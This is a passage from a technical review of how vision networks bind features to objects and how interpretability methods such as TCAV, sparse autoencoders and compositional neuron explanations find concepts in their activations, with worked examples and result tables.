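The matrix helps with binding, but Koishigarina and colleagues did not test it on combinations as new as those in Lewis and colleagues' experiment. *How can embedding models bind concepts?* (Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh, 2026) examines why such new combinations are difficult. It found that CLIP's embedding of a scene is roughly the sum of one embedding per object, which explains why a probe can find the objects. But the embedding for "red cube" does not follow in any simple way from "red" and "cube".

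Small networks were trained to predict CLIP's embedding of a scene from a list of its objects' colours and shapes, then tested on objects left out of training. Probes could usually read the individual concepts from the predicted embeddings, but for image embeddings they never identified the correct objects more than 20% of the time. CLIP seems to memorise many combinations separately.

Some networks of this kind don't have this limit. Uselis and colleagues trained similar networks from scratch on artificial scenes with up to 125,000 possible objects. In the largest setting, accuracy on unseen objects rose from below chance to nearly perfect when training used 40% of the objects instead of 30%. Formulas that multiply concepts described the successful networks much better than formulas that only add them.

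A small example shows what multiplication contributes. Let red be 1 and blue −1, and let square be 1 and triangle −1. Multiply the two numbers for each object, then add the results:

red square and blue triangle: (1 × 1) + (−1 × −1) = 2

red triangle and blue square: (1 × −1) + (−1 × 1) = −2

Adding all four numbers without multiplying gives 0 for both scenes. The calculation with multiplication also works for combinations that were never in the training set, because each number belongs to a single colour or shape. Real networks use long lists of numbers, but the principle is the same.

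### Binding inside vision transformers

CLIP compresses a whole picture into one embedding, but a vision transformer also has a separate list of numbers for each patch. Huang and colleagues measured how much binding information each contains in DINOv2, a large vision transformer trained without labels. Each scene had 18 objects in six colours and six shapes. They measured uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a yes-or-no question with even odds.

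| What the probe reads | Bits recovered about which objects are present, out of 39.9 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| summary vector, linear probe | 5.7 | 14.3% |
| summary vector, best probe | 19.4 | 48.5% |
| all patches | 36.8 | 92.2% |

The linear probe is the most relevant to an ordinary classifier, whose last layer usually computes each class score as a weighted sum. Most of the probe's 5.7 bits were information about which features were present. Beyond that, it recovered 0.3 bits, or 0.8% of the binding information. A linear classifier on this summary vector could therefore use very little binding information in such crowded scenes, although training the whole network on the task might change the summary. Huang and colleagues also caution that the network may not use everything their probes can decode.

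Li and colleagues tested the simpler question of whether a probe could predict if two patches belong to the same object. The probe was right 90.2% of the time on DINOv2-Large, compared with 72.6% for always answering "different". Its accuracy was 84.2% on a transformer trained on ImageNet labels, 82.9% on CLIP, and only 76.3% on a transformer trained to fill in missing parts of pictures, so the ability seems to depend on the training task. When they shuffled the relevant part of the activations among patches, the network's features became less useful for outlining objects, though they say this doesn't establish a causal link between binding and performance on later tasks.

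These accuracies partly reflect the fact that patches of the same object are usually close together. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, found that the probe's estimated probability that two patches belong together falls with the distance d between them, roughly as

P = a × e^(−d/λ) + c.

On one collection of photographs, λ was about 5.5 patches and c about 0.43 for DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, so the part that depends on distance shrinks to 37% of its size with every 5.5 patches. In a separate measurement, accuracy on pairs from the same object fell from 97.5% for the smallest objects to 61.6% for the largest.

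Two objects of the same class are also harder to separate than two of different classes, by 12 to 13 percentage points. Li and colleagues saw something similar in a picture of three red cars, where later layers increasingly grouped patches from all the cars together. This makes the ambulance rule harder to apply when an ambulance is parked next to a plain van, because the network has to assign the cross to the right van. However, Singal found that the probe groups a part with its whole as readily as it groups two patches of the whole, and a rule about a cross on a van depends on grouping parts with wholes.

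### Models that answer questions about pictures

Multimodal language models, which take pictures and text and reply in words, usually receive all the patches and not just a summary. This gives them much more binding information than CLIP's matching step has, but they still make binding errors. Burden, Prunty and colleagues (2025), in *I Spy With My Model's Eye*, gave such models the classic search tasks. The advanced models found targets with a unique colour or size regardless of how many other objects there were, but showed capacity limits when the target was defined by a conjunction of features.

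Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, investigated the cause in Qwen2.5-VL, an open model. When it searched for a coloured letter, its attention went mostly to letters that shared the target's colour or shape. They trained one version to answer directly, and another to list each letter's position, colour and shape before answering. Both were nearly perfect on scenes with one target. Only the listing version still did well when there were several targets, even though extra targets should make the task easier. In a counting task, the direct version's accuracy fell to 0% when there were more objects than in its training examples.

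Haputhanthri and colleagues compare the listing to the way people attend to one object at a time. The listing also turns each combination of features into text, so the model can find "green T" in its own list. This is a good way to get correct answers, but it doesn't show that the model can bind the same features in a single pass. However, Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, found a mechanism inside such models that tracks objects by their positions, and traced binding errors to failures of that mechanism.

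Newer models still have serious trouble with some visual tasks. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), GPT-5.5 solved 10.6% of the problems and Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5%, while people solved 96.1%. But the problems involve skills such as counting connected shapes and following a path, so the scores do not measure binding alone.

### What a correct label is evidence for

If a picture has only one object, it contains something red and a triangle exactly when it contains a red triangle. Most pictures of ambulances are close to this case, because a cross in the picture is nearly always on the vehicle. The label "ambulance" is therefore correct whether the network requires a cross on the van, accepts a cross anywhere, or adds up evidence from separate patches. Some datasets, such as Elements, avoid this problem by putting several objects in each picture.

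A picture of several objects is not enough to test whether a classifier matches features to the right object if those features go together in predictable ways. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026) tests classifiers made from image generators, which choose the caption that best helps the generator predict the noise added to a picture. It compares fruit in natural colours with pictures of orange strawberries and purple bananas, and traces binding errors to colours and objects that often occurred together in training. These learned associations can also produce correct answers. A model that labels a banana "yellow" in a bowl with a strawberry may have used the banana's colour, or only the fact that bananas are usually yellow. Testing the model on a purple banana next to something yellow would show which it used.

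A network that labels both pictures in a swapped pair correctly must be using more than the feature code. Showing that it has learned a general rule also requires pairs with combinations that were absent from training, because CLIP, after further training, had high accuracy on familiar pairs and almost none on new ones. For an ambulance, one could put the cross on an unusual part of the van in one picture and on a nearby wall in the other.

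If a network passed such tests, that would be evidence that its decision rule requires the cross to be on the van. It would not show that the network combines separate representations of the cross and the van internally, because a network with enough templates of whole ambulances could also pass.

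## Looking for the concepts in the network's activations

If a network composes "ambulance" from a van and a cross, something in its activations should vary with the presence of a van, and something else with the presence of a cross. To look for these, researchers can start from a named concept and find a direction in the activations that matches it, or they can first break the activations into directions and then work out what each one represents.

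### Starting from a name

Given pictures with crosses and randomly chosen pictures, a linear probe for "cross" learns weights v and a constant b such that, as far as possible,

a · v + b > 0 when the picture has a cross, and a · v + b ≤ 0 when it doesn't.

Here a is the activation, and a · v is the sum of its numbers, weighted by the entries of v. The boundary between the two groups is a flat surface, and v is perpendicular to it. Been Kim and colleagues introduced this use of probes in 2018 and called v a concept activation vector.

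Training a probe takes few labelled pictures. In *On the Performance of Concept Probing*, de Sousa Ribeiro, Leote and Leite (2025) trained probes on eight image classifiers and found that 250 pictures per concept gave, on average, 97.3% of the best accuracy they measured. Randomly flipping 20% of the labels did more harm, lowering accuracy by 9.3% of its value. In the CUB-200 bird collection, 18.2% of the labels for the attributes they chose were wrong, and nearly all of these marked an absent attribute as present. Training on those labels lowered accuracy by 13.1%.

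One of the classifiers recognises German traffic signs. The researchers follow the 1968 Convention on Road Signs and Signals in describing a stop sign by its octagonal shape, red ground and white "stop" symbol, and they probed for several concepts of this kind. Probes worked better for concepts relevant to a network's task than for irrelevant ones, which suggests that training tends to preserve useful information. But de Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues caution that a network may not follow the human description when it does its task. For example, no other road sign is an octagon, so a network could identify stop signs by shape alone even if a probe can detect the red ground in its activations.

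### The TCAV score

TCAV, which ACE uses to rank its groups of segments, goes a step further and measures whether the class score responds to the direction. Let h(a) be the class score that the remaining layers compute from the activation a. The sensitivity of the score to a concept in picture x is

S(x) = [h(a + εv) − h(a)] / ε = ∇h(a) · v,

where ε is a vanishingly small step and the gradient ∇h(a) lists how fast the score rises with each number in the activation. The TCAV score is the share of the class's pictures for which S(x) is positive.

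Suppose the activation has two numbers, the direction for "cross" is (0.6, 0.8), and there are four pictures of ambulances:

| Picture | Gradient of the ambulance score | Sensitivity to "cross" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, −1) | 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4 |
| 2 | (3, 1) | 1.8 + 0.8 = 2.6 |
| 3 | (1, −2) | 0.6 − 1.6 = −1.0 |
| 4 | (0, 0.1) | 0 + 0.08 = 0.08 |

Three of the four sensitivities are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75. The fourth picture counts as much as the second, although its sensitivity is about thirty times smaller. A high TCAV score therefore means that moving along the direction raises the class score for most pictures, possibly by very little.

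Meaningless directions also get scores, usually close to 0.5. Researchers therefore train many probes for the concept, each with a different random set of negative pictures, and compare their scores with the scores of probes trained to tell one random set of pictures from another.

Even a significant TCAV score doesn't show whether a network computes a conjunction or a sum. Let s be the amount of stripes in a picture and t the amount of triangle, and suppose that one network scores "striped triangle" as s + t and another as s × t. The sensitivity to stripes is 1 in the first network and t in the second. In pictures of the class, s and t are both 1, so both networks get TCAV scores of 1 for both concepts. In pictures without a triangle, the sensitivity to stripes is still 1 for the sum but 0 for the product. TCAV uses only pictures of the class, so its scores don't reflect this difference.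 A test for conjunction could compute the same sensitivity on pictures that lack one of the concepts.

### Striped triangles and solid red squares

The Elements dataset lets researchers compare TCAV scores with a known rule. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) describe a program that draws four objects in each picture and gives each one a colour, a shape and a texture. Every combination of two or three of these properties is a class, such as "striped triangles" or "solid red squares", so every class is a conjunction by construction. A picture belongs to every class it has an example of. The simple version has three colours, four shapes and three textures, which make 69 classes (33 pairs and 36 triples). A picture with a striped square and a plain triangle but no striped triangle doesn't belong to "striped triangles", so the classifier also has to match textures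 to shapes. A small convolutional network trained on the standard version reached 99.98% accuracy on held-out pictures.

The probes had an easier task because all four objects are red in the positive pictures for "red", so a probe can succeed by measuring how much red the picture contains, without representing which object is red. Finding good directions for "striped" and "triangle" is therefore no evidence that the network binds them to the same object.

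Probes for shapes were more than 93% accurate in every layer that Nicolson and colleagues analysed, though they left out one early layer where some probes did worse. Yet the TCAV scores for the shape "cross" in the class "solid red squares" contradicted each other. The cross direction seemed to count towards the class in one layer and against it in the next, so someone who probed only one of these layers would have missed the contradiction.

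To see how common this is, the researchers computed a consistency score for each concept and class:

consistency = |2 × (share of layers where TCAV is above the random baseline − 0.5)|.

With eight layers, the score is 1 if they all agree, 0.75 if one disagrees and 0 if they split evenly. The mean was 0.841 for Elements. It was 0.868 for eight layers of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, across 16 concepts and six classes. Most layers therefore agree most of the time, but 23% of the scores for Elements and 14% of those for ImageNet were 0.5 or lower. On ImageNet, that means at least two of the eight layers disagreed with the rest. Probe accuracy doesn't show where layers disagree. Probes for "striped" were over 96% accurate in all the ResNet layers tested, but stripes appeared to raise the score for "tiger" only in a late layer and to make no difference in earlier ones.

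The disagreement may be due to how networks compute as well as to errors in the method. Nicolson and colleagues prove that directions in two layers can have the same effect on every input only if the calculation between the layers is linear, apart from a possible repeating pattern. Most networks include a step called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Adding 1 to a ReLU input of 2 raises the output from 2 to 3, but adding 1 to an input of −3 leaves the output at 0, so no single change in the later layer can match both effects.

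The researchers suspect that the directions capture different components of a concept in different layers. When they generated pictures to match the "car" direction as closely as possible, earlier layers produced box-like objects and later layers produced recognisable sections of cars. A researcher testing an ambulance rule that includes "car-shaped" may therefore be testing for boxes instead of cars if they use an earlier layer.

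### Why red appeared to matter

Another experiment changed which properties could occur together. In the ordinary version of Elements, where all combinations are equally common, only "striped" and "triangle" had high TCAV scores across several layers for the class "striped triangles". In a second version, only triangles could be red, though triangles could also be blue or green. A network trained on this version also had a high score for "red", although colour is irrelevant to the class.

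The directions for "red" and "triangle" had become slightly similar, which is enough to produce a high score. Suppose the first number in an activation measures red and the second measures triangle, and the class score depends only on the second. If the probe for "red" finds the direction (0.98, 0.2), the sensitivity is 0.98 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 in every picture. Since the sensitivity is always positive, the TCAV score for "red" is 1.

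Nicolson and colleagues argue that the network itself probably doesn't use red. Of 5,000 test pictures, 2,374 contained a striped triangle, and the network classified all of these correctly. Many striped triangles are blue or green, so this is strong evidence that the network doesn't require red, but weak evidence that red has no influence. Anything red in this version of the dataset is a triangle, so a network that followed the rule "striped and (triangle or red)" would give the same labels, as would one that added a small bonus for red.

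A red striped square would help to distinguish these possibilities, but this version of the dataset excludes such squares from both the training and test pictures. The program could easily draw some, but the network would never have seen a red square before, so a wrong answer might be due to the novelty of the picture. A fair test would compare each red square with the same square in blue, using both plain and striped squares.

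The choice of negative pictures can also change what a direction represents. Nicolson and colleagues looked for "regular vascular structures" and "irregular vascular structures" in a skin-cancer classifier. The directions for these two concepts should be roughly opposite. But when the negative pictures for both were ones labelled as having no vascular structures, the direction for "regular" was more similar to "irregular" than to any other concept. Both probes had probably learned something about whether blood vessels were present. Many TCAV scores for the medical concepts were still consistent across layers, so consistent scores don't guarantee that a direction represents the concept it is named after.

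If all the positive pictures for the ambulance's cross show it on a van, a probe with random negatives could succeed by detecting vans. Using vans without crosses as negatives removes that shortcut, and adding pictures of crosses on tents and walls to the positives helps separate the cross from the vehicle.

A probe's direction can also encode position, as it did when Nicolson and colleagues trained a probe on stripes that were always on the left. For the class "striped triangles on the left", TCAV scores were high for stripes on the left but often no different from the random baseline for stripes on the right. Sensitivity to position is useful when the category depends on location, but misleading when, for example, every cross in the probe's training pictures happens to be in the middle.

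### Reading a concept and adding one

Another problem with TCAV is that the best direction for detecting a concept may differ from the direction in which the concept changes the activation. Suppose a network represents red by adding (1, 0) to the activation and a cross by adding (1, 1). A picture with an amount r of red and c of cross then has the activation (r + c, c). Subtracting the second number from the first gives r, so the best direction for detecting red is (1, −1) rather than (1, 0).

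But moving the activation by (1, −1) adds two units of red and removes one unit of cross, since 2 × (1, 0) − (1, 1) = (1, −1). If the class score is just c, its sensitivity to this direction is −1 in every picture. The TCAV score for "red" is then 0, which suggests that red counts against the class even though it has no effect on the class score.

A method called Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs learns the two directions separately. In *Why Fake?*, Vanian, Doumanoglou and Zarpalas (2026) used it to find 16 concepts in a network that detects faked faces, then named them by looking at where they were active. Several concepts, including one that overlapped mostly with hair and another with the background, were present in the activations but hardly affected the network's decision.

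The researchers also copied the concept amounts from one picture's activation into another's. The network's answer then matched its answer for the first picture 87.34% of the time. This supports the claim that the 16 concepts together contain most of the information the network uses, although some agreement is inevitable with only two possible answers.

### Starting from the activations

Vanian and colleagues did not begin with a list of names. Most methods of this kind treat the search for concepts as a factorisation problem. A researcher divides each picture into regions, records the activation at each region, and stacks these into a table A with one row per region. Non-negative matrix factorisation then looks for two smaller tables whose product is close to A:

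A ≈ U Wᵀ, with no negative numbers in U or W.

Each column of W is a direction, and the matching column of U gives the amount of that direction in each region. Because no entry of U or W is negative, the method can build an activation only by adding directions. CRAFT and ICE use factorisations of this kind to find concepts. FACE adds a penalty for changes in the network's predictions when the rebuilt activations replace the real ones.

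*Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) places ACE in the same framework. ACE's clustering amounts to a factorisation in which each segment gets exactly one concept. A segment that shows a red cross can therefore belong to a "red", "cross" or "red cross" group, but it can't belong to both the "red" and "cross" groups.

Sparse autoencoders are the main recent alternative. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that turns each activation a into a much longer list of amounts z, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation from a dictionary D of directions:

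z = encoder(a), a ≈ z D.

A common version, called TopK, keeps only the k largest amounts and sets the rest to zero. For an activation of 768 numbers, Fel and colleagues typically used a dictionary of 3,840 directions. In their tests, sparse autoencoders rebuilt activations better than the older methods. On DINOv2, with 2,000 directions, the TopK version had an R² of 89.5%, compared with 67.4% and 55.5% for two variants of matrix factorisation.

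Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CFM*, trained a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's activations for individual patches and named general directions after the words with the closest CLIP embeddings. They also arranged the concepts in a hierarchy, where one concept is the parent of another if it is active in nearly all the patches where the other is active. Suppose "wheel" is active in three patches with strengths 3, 2 and 1, and "motor car" is active in the first two. The link from "wheel" to "motor car" then has a strength of (3 + 2) / (3 + 2 + 1) = 0.83.

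The relation covers kinds as well as parts, so it is not strictly a decomposition. In the researchers' example, "turtle" could be the parent of both "turtle shell" and "leatherback turtle". The relation also shows only that the concepts occur together, so "wheel" could be a child of "motor car" even if the network recognised cars without using their wheels.

### What a good reconstruction leaves open

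Different sets of directions can rebuild the same activations equally well. Imagine two patches with the activations (3, 1) and (2, 2), and two candidate dictionaries:

| Dictionary | Patch (3, 1) | Patch (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| red = (1, 0), cross = (0, 1) | 3 red + 1 cross | 2 red + 2 cross |
| red = (1, 0), red cross = (1, 1) | 2 red + 1 red cross | 2 red cross |

Both reconstructions are exact, and neither uses a negative amount of any concept. The first dictionary has separate directions for red and cross, while the second has a single direction for "red cross" and none for crosses in general. We can't determine from the reconstructions which description matches how the network computes.

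Sparsity favours the second dictionary, which needs three non-zero amounts instead of four. A sparse autoencoder may therefore merge concepts that often occur together, whether or not the network treats them as one. As with the cross and the light, an unusual combination would distinguish the two dictionaries, such as a patch with a white cross and the activation (0, 2). The first dictionary rebuilds it as 2 cross, while the second would need −2 red, which the method forbids.

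The same ambiguity appears in practice when researchers train a sparse autoencoder twice. *PhysSAE* (2026), which studies networks for physics problems, notes that different dictionaries can reach the same reconstruction and sparsity. Fel and colleagues measured the effect on vision models. They changed only the random starting point between two runs, paired the directions from the two runs as closely as possible, and averaged the pairs' cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. TopK autoencoders on DINOv2 averaged 0.54, while the two matrix factorisations averaged about 0.93. In one case, the second most important concept for "rabbit" had no close counterpart in another run, where its best match had a cosine of 0.58.

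Fel and colleagues say that roughly half of the concepts recur in a new run and the rest are new. An average of 0.54 would also result if every direction changed by a similar amount. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found a large group of directions that recur across runs and a smaller group that don't, which gives some support to Fel and colleagues' reading, though it studied language models.

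It also compared a trained language model with a randomly initialised one, and the recurring group almost disappeared in the random model. People can find plausible explanations even for directions that don't recur. Someone who sees crosses in all the pictures that most activate a direction should therefore check whether the direction appears in a second run.

### The dispute over archetypal autoencoders

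Fel and colleagues proposed archetypal autoencoders as a remedy. These build each direction as a weighted average of real activations, plus an optional small deviation. To make this practical, the researchers first group the activations into clusters, then take weighted averages of the cluster centres. Average similarity between runs rose from 0.54 to 0.93, and the R² stayed at 89.3%.

Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, argue that this improvement comes from the starting point. Every run of the archetypal autoencoder began with the same cluster centres as its dictionary, so two dictionaries were identical before training started. The ordinary autoencoders began from different random dictionaries. To separate the two explanations, Brzozowski and Chung gave an ordinary autoencoder the cluster centres as its starting point and left out the archetypal constraint. Their results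 for DINOv2, with their distances converted to similarities, were as follows:

| Autoencoder | Average similarity between runs | R² |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary, random start | 0.567 | 0.573 |
| archetypal, shared start | 0.757 | 0.542 |
| ordinary, shared start | 0.932 | 0.570 |

The ordinary autoencoder with a shared start was the most stable, so the constraint was not needed for stability. In a separate test on a language model, archetypal autoencoders began from different random starts. Their dictionaries grew more alike during training, but more slowly than those of ordinary autoencoders.

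This is a convincing explanation of the original stability result, though the evidence from vision is narrow. The DINOv2 test used only pictures of rabbits and one group of settings, and it did not include archetypal autoencoders with different random starts. *Aligned Training* (2026), by the same two researchers, reports another change to training that does make dictionaries from different random starts more similar.

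The critique also doesn't affect two of Fel and colleagues' other results. In one test, they made collages of four objects, such as gems, drawn from a set of 9 to 20, and checked whether each object had a direction that signalled its presence. Archetypal autoencoders were 94.8% accurate on DINOv2, compared with 81.4% for TopK. Always answering "absent" would be right 56% of the time with 9 objects and 80% with 20, so the archetypal result is well above that range.

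In the other test, they compared each dictionary with the classifier's last-layer weights for each class. Archetypal dictionaries contained closer matches. These may help find directions that affect the output, but it is doubtful that they help with decomposition, because a direction that matches the weights for "ambulance" represents the whole category and doesn't reveal any of its parts.

### Fixing the names first

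Language-Anchored Decomposition, by Akash and colleagues, combines the two approaches. It keeps the factorisation A ≈ S Wᵀ but fixes S in advance, so that each column of S corresponds to a named concept, and learns only the directions in W.

The names are a language model's 25 short descriptions of each class. To fill in S, the method draws a small red circle at one position in a picture after another and asks CLIP how well each marked picture matches each description. The similarities form a rough map of where the concept is. Finally, the method finds the non-negative directions W that minimise

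½ ‖A − S Wᵀ‖²,

which is half the sum of the squared errors in the rebuilt activations. For a new picture, W stays fixed, and the method estimates the amounts of each concept from the classifier's activations without using CLIP.

Akash and colleagues evaluated the concepts by insertion and deletion. Insertion measures how well the prediction recovers as the most important concepts are added back, and deletion measures how far it deteriorates as they are removed. A higher score is better on both. They tested a ResNet-34 on 500 ImageNet classes and a ResNet-50 on 364 scene types from the Places365 dataset.

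| Method | Insertion, ImageNet | Deletion, ImageNet | Insertion, Places365 | Deletion, Places365 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language-Anchored Decomposition | 0.973 | 0.902 | 0.972 | 0.880 |
| FACE | 0.952 | 0.939 | 0.925 | 0.919 |
| CRAFT | 0.918 | 0.808 | 0.868 | 0.828 |
| ICE | 0.907 | 0.545 | 0.887 | 0.631 |

The named concepts did best on insertion, and FACE did best on deletion. The researchers explain that FACE can use any direction that affects the prediction, including ones nobody can interpret, while their method is limited to what the 25 named concepts cover.

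They also tested the method without its language anchor, by learning S from the activations instead of fixing it. On ImageNet, the rebuilt activations still preserved the network's predictions, and insertion fell only from 0.973 to 0.942, but deletion fell from 0.902 to 0.507. So two factorisations can preserve the predictions equally well and still differ greatly in how much removing their main concepts changes them. Preserving the predictions is an especially easy test here, because the method fits a separate W for each class. Even if W captured only the average ambulance, the network would probably still classify most rebuilt ambulance pictures as ambulances.

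The drop in deletion is good evidence that CLIP's maps help find directions that matter to the classifier, but weaker evidence that the directions are named correctly. The calculation uses the maps but not the words, so swapping the labels "front grille" and "paramedics nearby" afterwards would leave every score unchanged. A useful control would be to fix S with maps for unrelated descriptions, such as those for bananas, and see how far deletion falls.

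Both of those labels come from the researchers' results for the ImageNet class "ambulance", along with "ambulance text" and "urban street setting". Like SECA's tables, this list includes surroundings as well as parts of the vehicle. The method's filters should have excluded "ambulance text", since it contains the class name. A front grille is as common on moving vans as on ambulances, so its presence on the list doesn't mean it separates the two.

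Results on other kinds of images show that the deletion score depends heavily on where the named concepts are found. For photographs of the retina, where signs of disease are small and distinct, the score was 0.954, compared with 0.863 for FACE. For skin lesions it was only 0.418, though still better than the other methods tested. Concepts such as "irregular shape" mapped mainly to the edge of the lesion, so removing them left the evidence in its interior intact.

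On a vision transformer, the method preserved 98% of the predictions and had an insertion score of 0.98, but its deletion score was 0.02. This transformer makes its prediction from a summary token, a separate list of numbers that gathers information from the patches. The researchers left that token unchanged, so it still carried the original information after they removed concepts from the patches. The unchanged token could also explain the high insertion score. The maps were also poor, and the one for "large ears" covered an elephant's whole head.

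### Why adding concepts is not combining them

In the ResNets, Akash and colleagues decomposed the last activation before the network averages over positions and computes the class scores. Everything after this point is linear. Let mₖ be the average amount of concept k in a picture, wₖ its direction, and c the weights for the class. Then

class score = m₁(c · w₁) + m₂(c · w₂) + … + remainder,

where the remainder contains a constant and whatever the factorisation failed to rebuild. With the remainder held fixed, the AND-interaction between any two concepts is zero, as it is for distant parts in a BagNet.

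Nicolson and colleagues did not compute TCAV scores for the last convolutional layer because the gradient there is the same for every picture. A direction therefore raises the class score for all pictures or for none, so its TCAV score can only be 1 or 0.

The network's final answer can still behave like a conjunction, as it could with Lovering and Pavlick's 18 classes. An earlier layer may already have combined the van and the cross. The combination could then appear at the last layer as a single direction for "van with a cross", or a factorisation could divide it among several named concepts. The list of directions looks much the same either way. Distinguishing these cases requires tracing how the network produces each direction from earlier layers, where a unit can stay at zero until both of its inputs are present.

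## Reading the combination from single units and their connections

To find out how a network arrives at "van with a cross", we first need to know what the parts of its earlier layers respond to. The simplest parts are single units, each of which is one of the numbers in a layer's activation. In a convolutional network, a unit has a value at every position in the picture, so its values form a coarse map of where it responds.

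Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, matched units to concepts by comparing these maps with labelled pictures. Their collection, Broden, has labels for 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, parts, objects and scenes, most of them marked pixel by pixel. For each unit, they set a threshold that only the highest 0.5% of its values exceed, counting every position in every picture. They then enlarged the map to the size of the picture, called the pixels above the threshold active, and computed the intersection over union:

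IoU = (pixels that are active and labelled) / (pixels that are active, labelled or both).

Both counts cover the whole collection. The score is 1 if the two regions are identical and 0 if they share no pixels. A unit counted as a detector for its best-matching concept if its score for that concept was above 0.04.

That cut-off is less lenient than it looks, because the threshold keeps many scores low. If a concept covers 5% of all pixels and the unit is active on 0.5%, the score can't exceed 0.5 / 5 = 0.1, even if every active pixel shows the concept.

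A more serious worry is that, with so many concepts to choose from, a unit might match one by chance. To test this, Bau and colleagues replaced the 256 units of one layer with random mixtures of them. The mixtures contained the same information, so the rest of the network could in principle use them equally well, but they matched 80% fewer distinct concepts. This is good evidence that the original matches were not luck. People also accepted 71% of the labels for interpretable units in the last convolutional layer, compared with 91% of labels written by other people. They accepted only 37% of the labels for interpretable units in the first layer.

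### Adding "and", "or" and "and not"

A single label can't describe a unit that responds only to crosses on vans. Suppose such a unit is active on 100,000 pixels of a collection, and compare that region with several labels (the numbers are invented, in thousands of pixels):

| Label | Labelled | Labelled and active | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| cross | 200 | 80 | 80 / 220 = 0.36 |
| van | 1,000 | 90 | 90 / 1,010 = 0.09 |
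| van or cross | 1,100 | 95 | 95 / 1,105 = 0.09 |
| cross and not van | 100 | 5 | 5 / 195 = 0.03 |
| van and cross | 100 | 75 | 75 / 125 = 0.60 |

The conjunction fits the unit's activity much better than either concept alone. It misses a few active pixels that "cross" covers, but it excludes the crosses on tents and walls, where the unit is mostly inactive.

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, automated the search for such formulas. Their beam search starts with single concepts and keeps the ten with the highest IoU. It joins each of these to further concepts with "and", "or" or "and not", keeps the best ten results, and repeats this to build formulas of up to ten concepts. They applied it to the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 that recognises scenes. The average IoU rose from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with ten. One unit matched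 "bullring" with an IoU of 0.05, but a formula of ten concepts reached 0.17 and showed that the unit responds to sports fields other than football fields.

Mu and Andreas then inspected a random sample of 128 units and judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination. The other 31% were polysemantic, responding to at least some unrelated things. Of the 88 meaningful units, 50 had formulas made of related words, such as kinds of tower. Another 28 had formulas whose terms shared a visual pattern that had no label of its own. For example, "cradle or bus or fire escape" described a unit that responds to vertical rails. The remaining ten had formulas of the form "A and not B", such as "(water or river) and not blue".

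This modestly supports the idea that units compute conjunctions. Many of the published formulas are lists joined by "or", and the "and not" units make up only 8% of the sample. Some formulas contain a plain "and", such as "pillow or (bed and bedroom)", which four units shared. Here "bedroom" labels the whole picture, so the second part means a bed in a bedroom.

The method also cannot find some conjunctions, because its "and" applies to individual pixels. A pixel on the van's cross can be labeled both "van" and "cross", so "van and cross" excludes a cross on a tent behind the van. But no pixel belongs to both a cross and a flashing light, so "cross and light" matches no pixels and scores 0, even for a unit that responds only when both are present. Mu and Andreas left relations such as "above" and "below" for later work.

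### When a longer formula fits by luck

Allowing more concepts can't lower the best possible score, since a short formula is still available. It can also be easy to raise a low score with "or". Suppose a formula has an intersection of I pixels and a union of U, and a new concept adds i active pixels and e inactive ones. The active pixels were already in the union, so the new score is (I + i) / (U + e), which is higher than the old one whenever

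i / e > I / U.

At the average single-concept score of 0.059, adding a concept raises the score if more than about one in 18 of the pixels it adds are active. Only one in 200 pixels is active overall, so most unrelated concepts would not raise the score. But Broden includes concepts with as few as ten pictures, and the search tries more than a thousand concepts at each step, so a few will probably raise it by chance. This could make a unit look more polysemantic than it is.

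The experiment with random mixtures addresses this objection for single concepts, but not for formulas of ten concepts. A better check would be to find the formula using half of the pictures and compute its score on the other half.

Beam search may also miss better formulas. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) presents an algorithm that is guaranteed to find the best formula of up to three concepts. With 1,198 concepts and three ways of joining them, there are 9 × 1198 × 1197 × 1196, or about 15 billion, three-concept formulas, counting different orders separately. The algorithm estimates the highest score that any extension of a partial formula could reach, and discards the partial formula if another is certain to do better.

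| Network | Units where beam search missed the best formula | Average IoU for those units, beam search | Average IoU for those units, best formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 9% | 0.073 | 0.077 |
| AlexNet | 23% | 0.046 | 0.049 |
| DenseNet-161 | 39% | 0.039 | 0.041 |

The exact search took about 96 minutes per unit on the ResNet, roughly as long as ordinary beam search. A faster beam search guided by the same estimates took two minutes. The improvements in IoU are small, so the search method is not the main reason formulas fit poorly. The best of 15 billion formulas could also fit a unit by chance.

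A small improvement in score can still change the logic. For one unit, beam search gave "(table or sink) and white", while the best formula was "(white and table) or sink". In other cases, two different formulas had the same score. For example, "(ball pit or flower) and not dining room" and "(flower and not dining room) or ball pit" fit one unit equally well because the collection has no pictures of a ball pit in a dining room, the same problem as with the cross and the light. The first formula suggests that the unit does not respond to ball pits in dining rooms, but no picture in the collection can test this, and La Rosa and Gilpin call the formula partly "unverified".

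### Weaker responses and missing labels

The threshold can also make the formula misleading, because the formula describes only the strongest 0.5% of a unit's responses. Suppose a unit has a value of 10 for large crosses, which are all on vans, and 4 for small crosses, which are on first-aid boxes. With a threshold of 8, the best formula is "van and cross", even though the unit responds to every cross.

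La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) raise this objection in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*. To address it, they divide a unit's values into several ranges and find a formula for each. In the example, the lower range would reveal the crosses on boxes. If the unit required a van, those crosses would not appear in any range of high values.

A higher IoU in the lowest range is not evidence of a better explanation, because the search often returns the same uninformative formula for that range, regardless of the unit. For a scene network with five ranges, the average IoU was 0.219 in the lowest range and 0.070 in the highest.

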